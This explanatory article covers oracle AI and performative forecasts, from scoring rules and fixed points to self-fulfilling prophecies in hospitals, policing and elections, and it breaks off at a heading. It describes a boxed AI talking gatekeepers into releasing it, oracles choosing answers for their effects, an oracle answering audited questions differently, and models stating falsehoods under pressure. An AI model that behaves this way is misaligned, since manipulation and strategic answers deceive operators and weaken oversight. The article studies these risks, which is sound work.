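# AI systems that only inform: honest forecasts and plans when the answer itself can change events

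## What is an information-only AI, and how can an answer act on the world?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. The term covers a program that forecasts hospital admissions, a chat model that only replies to what people type, and a hypothetical machine that is far more intelligent than any person but only gives advice. An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions, such as booking hospital beds, sending emails or moving money, to bring about outcomes. The same model can be an oracle or an agent, depending on the software around it. The operator is the person or organisation that asks an oracle questions and decides what to do with the answers.

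Much of what operators want to know is about the future. A forecast is a stated probability for an event, or a stated expected value for a quantity, that nobody knows yet. Examples are a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and an expected profit of six million next year. Advice and plans also depend on forecasts, since recommending an action involves predicting its results. An oracle doesn't act on its answers itself, but people and software do, and their actions can change what the question was about.

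### Why an oracle looked safer than an agent

People discussed the idea before anyone gave it a full paper. In December 2005, on the SL4 mailing list, Michael Wilson described building an "Oracle" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred" might be too strong, but that an Oracle was attractive because its goal seemed easier to specify. It would answer a question within simple limits, rather than remake the world as humanity would want it. His sample goal was roughly to find the most accurate answer possible in five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and print it on ten pages. Before launching anything more ambitious, the machine's users could ask it what would happen if they did various things.

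Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and reviewed ways to control it. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, environmentalists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to put its own values into the machine, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. A specification that has to contain a whole set of human values is enormously longer than one that does not, so on this rough measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle.

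The agreement is limited because "answers accurately" is a clear standard only when the answer doesn't change the facts. If either of two answers would come true once people heard it, those groups would start arguing again about which one the machine should give.

The other reasons were more practical. A machine with no limbs or factory has fewer ways to escape, and operators can check its work. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes drawing a random sample of questions after the oracle has answered and testing those answers exhaustively. Drawing the sample afterward matters because an oracle that could tell which questions the operators will test might answer those differently.

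In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares oracles with "genies", which carry out one command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range objectives on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide, summarises the chapter as saying that a genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, and that anyone who plans to confine a genie tightly might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. However, Bostrom did not think it obvious which type is safest. Even an oracle that works exactly as intended gives a great deal of power to whoever asks the questions.

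Critics doubted the idea from the start. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system needs goals even to find good answers. Wilson, in the 2005 exchange, warned that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it optimise the world with the asker as intermediary. Confining an AI to a box also doesn't stop it from influencing people through conversation. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five typed conversations, and in three of them he persuaded the human gatekeeper to let the "AI" out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a perfect box and points out that even then "the AI can affect the world through its answers."

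### An honest answer can be false

A report is honest if it matches what the system expects, given that it makes the report. An honest report can still be false, because truth depends on whether the report matches the world. A forecaster who expects rain with 70% probability and announces 70% is honest even if the day is dry. One dry day does not show that the forecast was poor either, since about three in ten days with that forecast should be dry.

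Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a language model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then raised the same matter in a prompt that gave the model a reason to state something false. They measured honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Of the 30 models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In a set of 27 models, training computation correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models are old now and the figures will have changed, but a system can still become more accurate without becoming more honest.

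The test also depends on observing the model's belief in a neutral setting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Developers therefore tend to reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent with enough knowledge of its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. This result doesn't give developers a way to recognise an honest system, and they can reward truth only on matters they can observe.

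Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use "honest" in a stricter sense. They require a system to be calibrated (things it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time) and non-strategic, meaning that no preference about the effects of an answer influences the answer. They also allow for mistakes caused by thin data or a bad starting assumption. The non-strategic requirement rules out a system that chooses among forecasts that match its expectations equally well based on what each would bring about.

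### How an answer has effects

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, and researchers call such a forecast performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the published number when they decide whether to withdraw their money, so a high number makes the run more likely. A forecast can also make the event less likely, as when a warning of heavy traffic leads so many drivers to take other routes that the road stays clear.

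In other cases the forecast changes the operator's choice but not the event being forecast. Suppose a family asks how long the drive to the coast will take. They are told two hours by the motorway and ninety minutes by the back road, so they take the back road. The forecast had no effect on the motorway traffic, but it determined which route the family took. It also determined which forecast they could check, because they won't find out how long the motorway would have taken.

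A system can also influence readers through how it chooses its answer, even when every word is true. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example from the linguists Coleman and Kay. John has recently started going out with Mary, and asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Her choice of which truth to mention leaves John with a false belief. An oracle that answers in prose can likewise choose what to include, what to leave out and what to put first. Armstrong and O'Rourke already saw a weak version of this in news aggregators that show readers stories reinforcing their existing views.

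These routes call for different remedies. Restricting the oracle to a single number removes most of Mary's options, but it doesn't prevent the bank run, because one number is enough to start it. None of this requires bad intent on the machine's part, since even a completely honest forecast can cause a bank run. The designers decide whether the system gains anything from causing one when they choose how to score its answers.

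### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster privately believes that rain tomorrow has a 70% chance, and an employer wants to hear that number. The obvious payment scheme rewards exaggeration. It pays in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a 70% forecast of rain earns 70 cents if it rains and 30 cents if it stays dry. A forecaster who states a probability p expects to earn 0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p dollars, which is highest at p = 1. The forecaster therefore expects to earn the most by saying that rain is certain, which the forecaster does not believe.

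A proper scoring rule fixes this because forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. The standard example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Probabilities are at most one, so every score is zero or less, and closer to zero is better. The calculations for the forecaster who believes 70% are as follows.

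| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score, believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

Saying 90% instead of 70% raises the forecaster's score by a quarter of a point if it rains and lowers it by more than a point if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% therefore expects to score 0.7 × (−0.36) + 0.3 × (−1.20) = −0.61 with the honest forecast and 0.7 × (−0.11) + 0.3 × (−2.30) = −0.76 with the inflated one, which is about 0.15 points lower.

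The same holds for any belief. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the probability the forecaster states. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues use a general definition, in which S(p, q) is the expected score. A rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if S(q, q) is larger whenever p differs from q.

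Like the logarithmic score, the quadratic score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 is strictly proper. For a quantity such as next year's profit, a penalty equal to the squared error encourages a forecaster to report the expected value honestly, because that report minimises the expected penalty. The logarithmic score matters most for current AI because its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. During that training, a model forecasts the next piece of text under a strictly proper rule.

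All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. In the table, the 0.7 and the 0.3 stay the same whatever number the forecaster announces. The assumption is reasonable for rain, and it holds for a language model learning from a fixed body of text, because the model's guesses can't change what is already written. It fails for the newspaper and the bank, where the chance of a run depends on the published number, so changing the forecast also changes the odds that determine the score.

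Under these scoring rules, an honest forecaster's expected score depends on how predictable the event is. With the logarithmic rule, the best expected score is −0.69 for a fair coin toss and −0.06 for an event that is 99% certain. This is harmless while the forecaster cannot influence events, but it becomes dangerous when the forecaster's answers can change them and the operator rewards it for accuracy, because it can then improve its score by making the world easier to predict.

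Instructing such a system to use its influence well would require giving it the right values, which is the task people turned to oracles to avoid. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, consider a highly trusted oracle for the stock market. Whether it predicts a rise or a fall, people trade on the prediction and make it come true, so an oracle told to pick the better answer would have to judge which outcome is better for humanity. Rubi and Johannes would rather have an oracle that chooses its answer without considering the answer's consequences.

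Preventing the system from modelling its own influence is not a full solution either, because a forecast of Friday's withdrawals that left out Thursday's headline would be poor. Bengio and colleagues instead distinguish predicting what an answer will cause from choosing the answer because of what it will cause. Operators want the system to predict the effects of its answers, but they have good reason to fear it choosing answers for those effects. They therefore need to get the information without rewarding the system for the effects of giving it.

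## Can a forecast stay true once people react to it?

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast p, and let the response function f(p) be the real probability of the event once people have read the forecast. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat because a 70% chance stays 70% whatever the newspaper prints. For a bank run or a traffic jam, f(p) changes with p, and the forecast is correct only if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point. For example, 40% is a fixed point if the event has a 40% chance of happening once people have read "40%".

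### The question before AI

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes the opposite danger with an invented example, the Last National Bank, which is solvent and thriving in 1932. Depositors hear a rumour that the bank cannot pay and queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank really cannot pay.

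Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Whoever spread the belief can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he set aside the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

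Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition. The belief need not be false, because sometimes nothing beforehand makes it true or false, but a different belief would have to have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also misunderstand what happened, as when depositors don't see that their withdrawals sank the bank. A performative forecast doesn't require any such mistake. An oracle may predict that its own headline will cause a run, announce 90% for that reason, and be exactly right.

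Two papers from 1954 used a theorem from topology to argue that public forecasts can be correct even when people react to them. Herbert Simon asked whether polls could predict an election that they might themselves swing. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied a commodity market whose suppliers take a published price forecast into account. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains their reasoning in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. An economist who can solve the market's equations can predict the price privately. Publishing a forecast P changes the price to R(P), so the public forecast is correct only if R(P) = P. Such a P exists if R is continuous and bounded. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is getting the private prediction right.

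### When a correct forecast exists

A response function f is continuous if a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the real probability. For a yes-or-no event, a continuous f always has a fixed point. The gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because f(0) is a probability, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because f(1) is at most one. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends the result to forecasts that divide the probability among any number of outcomes, such as the candidates in an election.

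The proof also covers self-defeating forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends a small country road to people leaving a concert. So many drivers take the road that it clogs up and is no longer the fastest route. For a similar case with invented numbers, suppose a jam on the main road has a 90% chance if the app forecasts a 0% chance, and each ten percentage points added to the forecast divert enough drivers to lower the real chance by five points. A forecast of p then makes the real chance f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A 90% forecast would be badly wrong because it would lower the real chance to 45%, but a 60% forecast would be correct, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

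It is also the only correct forecast, because the app's influence is weak. The Lipschitz constant L of a response function is the smallest number for which changing the forecast by some amount never changes the real probability by more than L times that amount. Here L is 0.5. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point whenever L is below one. If there were two, a and b, then f(a) and f(b) would be as far apart as a and b, but an L below one requires them to be closer together.

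The forecaster can also find this fixed point by publishing a forecast, observing how often jams actually occur, publishing that frequency as the next forecast, and repeating the process. If the first forecast is 90%, the next four are 45%, 67.5%, 56.3% and 61.9%, and the error halves each time.

Palacio-Vera objects that a correct forecast may exist even if no forecaster can find it. To calculate it, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. The forecaster can instead revise the forecast by trial and error, but this requires the response function to stay the same between rounds. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic model has no memory, so the public reacts to every forecast as if it were the first, whereas drivers who have seen the app fail on four evenings may ignore it on the fifth.

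Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the work of Grunberg and Modigliani to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasts are based on a very narrow class of data.

### When people react at a threshold

The guarantee fails if f can jump. Suppose a mayor evacuates a riverside town whenever the forecast chance of drownings is above 50%. The chance is 80% if people stay and 10% if they leave. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast up to 50% keeps people at home and makes the real chance 80%, while any higher forecast empties the town and makes it 10%.

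Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors, who often decide which students get extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability falls below a fixed cutoff.

A less predictable mayor would restore the fixed point. If the chance of an evacuation order rises steadily from 0% at a forecast of 45% to 100% at a forecast of 55%, f is continuous again and has a fixed point at about 49.4%. However, f is so steep there that repeatedly revising the forecast does not lead to it. Announcing 50% makes the real chance 45%, announcing 45% makes it 80%, and announcing 80% makes it 10%. From then on, the forecasts alternate between 80% and 10%.

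Perdomo handles jumps by randomising the forecast. With the strict mayor, an oracle could announce exactly 50% in four cases out of seven and slightly more than 50% in the other three. The average real chance would be 4/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 10% = 50%, which matches the average forecast. He proves that an algorithm can learn such forecasts from experience, however jagged the response function is. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

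The algorithm doesn't require f to be known in advance, so it overcomes Palacio-Vera's objection where similar cases keep recurring, as in a school district with thousands of students. It is much less help with a single bank or a single flood. The forecasts are also correct only on average. Whenever the oracle announces exactly 50%, the real chance of drownings is 80%, and whenever it announces slightly more, the real chance is 10%.

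### A bank with three correct forecasts

The newspaper that forecasts a bank run has the opposite problem. Oesterheld and colleagues give it the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so those three forecasts are fixed points. Every other forecast is wrong once people have read it. If the newspaper announces 30%, the term is 1.5 × 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.054, and the real chance of a run is 24.6%. If it announces 70%, the term is 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.018, and the real chance is 71.8%. A newspaper that kept correcting itself, with depositors reacting in the same way each time, would publish these numbers:

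| Number of revisions | Starting at 30% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 24.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 10.5% | 82.4% |

The first column is heading for 10% and the second for 90%. Neither approaches 60%, although 60% is just as correct, because of the slope of f at each fixed point. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so each revision shrinks a small error to about two fifths of its size. Small errors also shrink at 90%, where the slope is 0.64. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so small errors grow by more than a fifth with each revision. A fixed point is stable if it attracts nearby forecasts and unstable if it repels them. A newspaper that starts at 59% ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends up at 90%.

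Palacio-Vera attributes these patterns to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a run. He finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. An analyst who says nothing may be unable to tell whether depositors will panic. Once a trusted forecaster publishes a number, all the depositors have the same reason to expect calm or panic, and they act on it.

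The newspaper therefore cannot use accuracy to decide which number to print. Imagine a hundred identical banks in separate towns. About ten will suffer runs if every local paper announces a 10% chance of a run, and about ninety will if every paper announces 90%. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find both sets of forecasts accurate. The auditor might not suspect that the forecasts had affected the outcomes because, as Biggs notes, some banks fail because they are insolvent, and from outside those failures look much like the ones caused by belief.

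### Is a fixed point enough for honesty?

Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can't draw any useful conclusion from an announced probability if the real one can be far from it. An oracle that misjudges how people will react can still be honest if it announces a fixed point of the response function it believes in.

By this standard, all three forecasts for the bank are honest, including the one that will probably ruin it. Under the stricter definition from Bengio and colleagues, it also matters why the oracle picked 90% over 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that fixed points are "not all one might care about". Ideally, they would like a system that does not consider its influence, and they suggest that operators could use an oracle only where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable. This advice is sensible but hard to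 follow, because in their model the forecaster knows f and the operator does not. The operator would need a trustworthy account of f before asking a question.

Publishing a forecast can lead to a bad outcome even when that forecast is the only fixed point. With the less predictable mayor, the only correct forecast is a 49.4% chance of drownings, and publishing it makes the odds of an evacuation about even. Falsely announcing 80% would get everyone out.

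Perdomo raises a related objection to accuracy as a goal. In his example, the real chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast up to 50%, and one point below it after that. Forecasts randomised around 50% pass every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast, but readers learn nothing from them because each outcome remains a coin toss. Announcing 0% or 100% would be off by one point but would make the outcome nearly certain. He concludes that a good predictor has to steer events, which people who want oracles for safety would see as the danger.

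The oracle could instead stay silent when it finds several fixed points or none, but people react to silence too. If a newspaper usually prints a number for each bank and leaves one out, depositors will wonder why. If it leaves out only the banks that a forecast could ruin, depositors can take the omission as a warning. Silence is safer when the operator decides in advance which questions the oracle will never answer, so a refusal reveals nothing about any particular bank.

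The oracle could also state the whole response function. This works well for the flood. The oracle can tell the mayor that the chance of drownings is 80% if people stay and 10% if they leave, and both statements remain true whatever the mayor decides. It works less well for the bank, because no depositor controls what the others do. Each would learn that the bank will probably survive if people stay calm and probably fail if they panic, but would still have to guess how the others will react. The function f also doesn't describe the effect of publishing the whole curve, because it covers only announcements of a single number. A bank regulator who received the curve in private could make better use of it, by lending the bank money or by deciding which forecast the public should see. A person would then choose between the 10% and 90% forecasts and could be held responsible for the choice.

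## What happens where forecasts already guide decisions?

The bank and the riverside town are invented, but hospitals, police forces and newspapers use forecasts every day, and researchers have measured or simulated some of the effects. The medical evidence starts with doctors' own forecasts, because computer models learn from the records that result from them.

### A prognosis that nobody can check

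When doctors restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest, the patient often stays in a coma. The doctors estimate the chance of waking, and if it looks very poor, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens and colleagues describe Hans, a 62-year-old whose tests suggest severe brain damage. Withdrawing life support may well be the right decision for him, but he will then die whether or not the prognosis was correct, so his doctors cannot learn from his case whether they were wrong.

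Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many of the patients who died this way might have recovered. They studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died in ways that left it uncertain whether they could have recovered. For 867 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected severe brain damage. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have held back some treatments.

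A panel of 38 specialists reviewed these cases in groups of three or four. Each specialist independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and survived to discharge if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | Every expert agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 cases (64%) | 227 cases (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 cases (31%) | 70 cases (5%) |
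| 10% or more | 203 cases (14%) | 18 cases (1%) |

A case counted toward the 64% in the first row if even one expert saw a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%, so most of these patients would probably have died anyway. However, the experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in a field where doctors rarely see what happens without withdrawal, both of which could have biased their estimates. When the researchers slipped in 30 patients who had recovered, the experts typically rated their chances above 50%, but the estimates for the patients who died can't be checked this way.

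The timing is also concerning, because half of the withdrawals for expected brain damage came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

A model trained on these records needs a rule for handling deaths after life support is withdrawn. If they all count as failures to recover, 26% of the Pittsburgh patients had a good outcome. If they all count as possible recoveries, the figure is 86%. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared two models using 1,254 patients from two American centres. One counted everyone who died after withdrawal as having failed to wake. The other treated their outcomes as unknown from the moment of withdrawal. The first predicted systematically worse outcomes for the patients who were most likely to have life support withdrawn.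 This doesn't prove that the second was right, because that model assumes that patients whose life support was withdrawn would have fared like similar patients whose treatment continued.

In *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022), De-Arteaga and Elmer describe four ways that machine learning can create or strengthen self-fulfilling prophecies. A model can pick up past doctors' mistaken pessimism from the data. Doctors' judgements and the model's predictions can then reinforce each other. A model can make new wrong predictions that come true when doctors act on them. A decision that used to be correct can also become a self-fulfilling prophecy when treatments improve.

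*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the last problem with a hypothetical hospital that rations ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the forecast falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't find out because it doesn't offer them the machine.

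### Passing the check while patients do worse

Even a model that starts out accurate can cause this kind of harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to limit it to the patients whom a model predicts will live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the people it would help.

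As an invented example, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The model learns these rates and forecasts 60% and 40%, and the centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a forecast above 50%. The patients with fast-growing tumours therefore get no radiotherapy, and their six-month survival falls to 20%.

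The centre then checks the model with a standard measure called the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one.

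| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| Survivors who had the higher forecast | 60% | 75% |
| Deaths that had the lower forecast | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, but the model's score has risen because withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups, so the model ranks patients better. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

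The AUC can also rise when the model helps patients. This would happen if the centre had previously given radiotherapy to nobody, and the model led it to treat patients with good prospects whom the treatment helped. To interpret the change, an auditor has to know whom the doctors treated before they had the model.

A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But an engineer might then retrain the model on the latest data. It would forecast 20%, the patients would still go untreated, and 20% would survive. The new forecast is a fixed point, so the model would pass both checks while the extra deaths continued.

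### When a useful warning looks like a mistake

The opposite happens when a forecast leads doctors to prevent what it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

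In another invented group of 200 patients, the model gives half a 60% risk of low blood pressure and the other half a 10% risk. Without a warning, those forecasts would be exactly right, with 70 cases and an AUC of 0.77. If doctors treat everyone in the high-risk group and cut the risk there to 15%, only 25 patients develop low blood pressure, but the AUC falls to 0.56, barely better than guessing. The model also seems to overstate the high-risk group's risk fourfold, since it forecast 60% and only 15% developed low blood pressure. A hospital that relied on these scores would switch off a warning that had prevented 45 cases.

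Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the similar example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A high-risk forecast can be useful and still turn out wrong, because it can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If the model was calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once doctors use it, it has changed no outcomes. Either the doctors' decisions stayed the same, or they changed only where the treatment has no effect. A hospital that wants a forecast to save lives should therefore expect the forecast's original predictions to become wrong.

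The researchers recommend measuring what happens to patients instead. A hospital system could randomly give some care teams access to the model, then compare patient outcomes between teams with and without it. In the radiotherapy example, the teams with the model would have more deaths, whatever its AUC. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials, but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the treatments may be out of date. Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces a model is cheaper, but other changes in care can distort the result.

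### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In policing, a forecast can change crime records even if it doesn't affect crime itself. Some police forces have used software to predict where crime will occur and have sent officers there. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software learns from those records, which don't include what officers would have found in the places they didn't visit.

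In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing with an urn that holds a ball for each recorded crime in two districts, with one colour per district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Even when crime is equally common in both districts, patrols can settle into an uneven split that depends on the old records and on luck. If the crime rates differ at all, the patrols eventually all go to the district with more crime.

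A simplified version shows how a small difference grows. Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in one district and 11% in a second, and the department divides each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's recorded crimes. With equal patrols, the second district has 11 of every 21 recorded crimes, or about 52%, which would be a fair share of patrols. But sending 52% of patrols there raises its share of the next month's records to about 55%, because it now has both more crime and more officers looking for it. The ratio of its patrols to the first district's grows by a tenth every month, so it gets 72% of patrols after ten months and 99% after fifty.

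Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated that the two areas with the most recorded incidents had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. At those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers then simulated a year of patrols 300 times with PredPol, a commercial system that American police forces were using at the time. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level.

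They proposed discarding some records before the software learned from them. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police would discard 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other. With equal crime rates, 90 records from the first district and 10 from the second would both shrink to nine. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split without changing the software.

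These results come from simulations, not real police forces. They also assume that officers' discoveries and residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and warn that their remedy might fail if it is wrong.

### Election forecasts and turnout

The public reads election forecasts directly. American news sites used to report mostly polls, such as 52% support for one candidate, but many now also publish each candidate's chance of winning. A small lead in the polls can mean a high chance of victory. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) that a candidate with 52% support, and a margin of error of four points, has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

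In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans an invented Senate race and gave them the expected vote share, the chance of winning or both. People who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. People who read the same forecast expressed as an 87% chance of winning expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote.

To test behaviour, the researchers ran a game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that the researchers had chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9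 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

The forecaster Nate Silver attacked the study, arguing that people who see probabilities are underconfident, which contradicts the researchers' explanation. The data give this some support, since people who read "87%" put their candidate's chance of winning at only 69.9% on average. But people who read the equivalent vote share put it even lower, at 59.6%, so the probability did make the race seem less close. Gelman rejected Silver's claim that the study should not have been published.

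Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question with Lucy Shen, raised a better objection. Their experiments also found that probabilities make a race look more one-sided, but the four that asked about voting found no significant effect on people's intentions (854 participants, p = 0.13). The first experiment by Westwood and colleagues found no clear effect on intentions either. Westwood's side replied that 93% of its participants said they would vote, which left little room for a difference, and that saying so takes no effort. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread the probabilities least in close races, where a few missing voters matter most. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether such forecasts could swing an election.

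The online voting game shows that a published probability can discourage people from paying a small cost to vote, but a dollar in a game is a poor substitute for civic duty and a queue at a polling station. Lower turnout also doesn't change the winner if both sides lose voters equally, and there was no sign that players on the leading team reacted differently from those on the trailing one. Westwood and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have lost more votes in 2016 because the audience for these forecasts leaned left, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the experiment.

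Real elections are unlikely to show soon whether forecasts change results. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper by Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are any good. Detecting how a forecast changed the result would be even harder, because nobody can rerun the election without the forecast.

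### Following a forecast that is wrong

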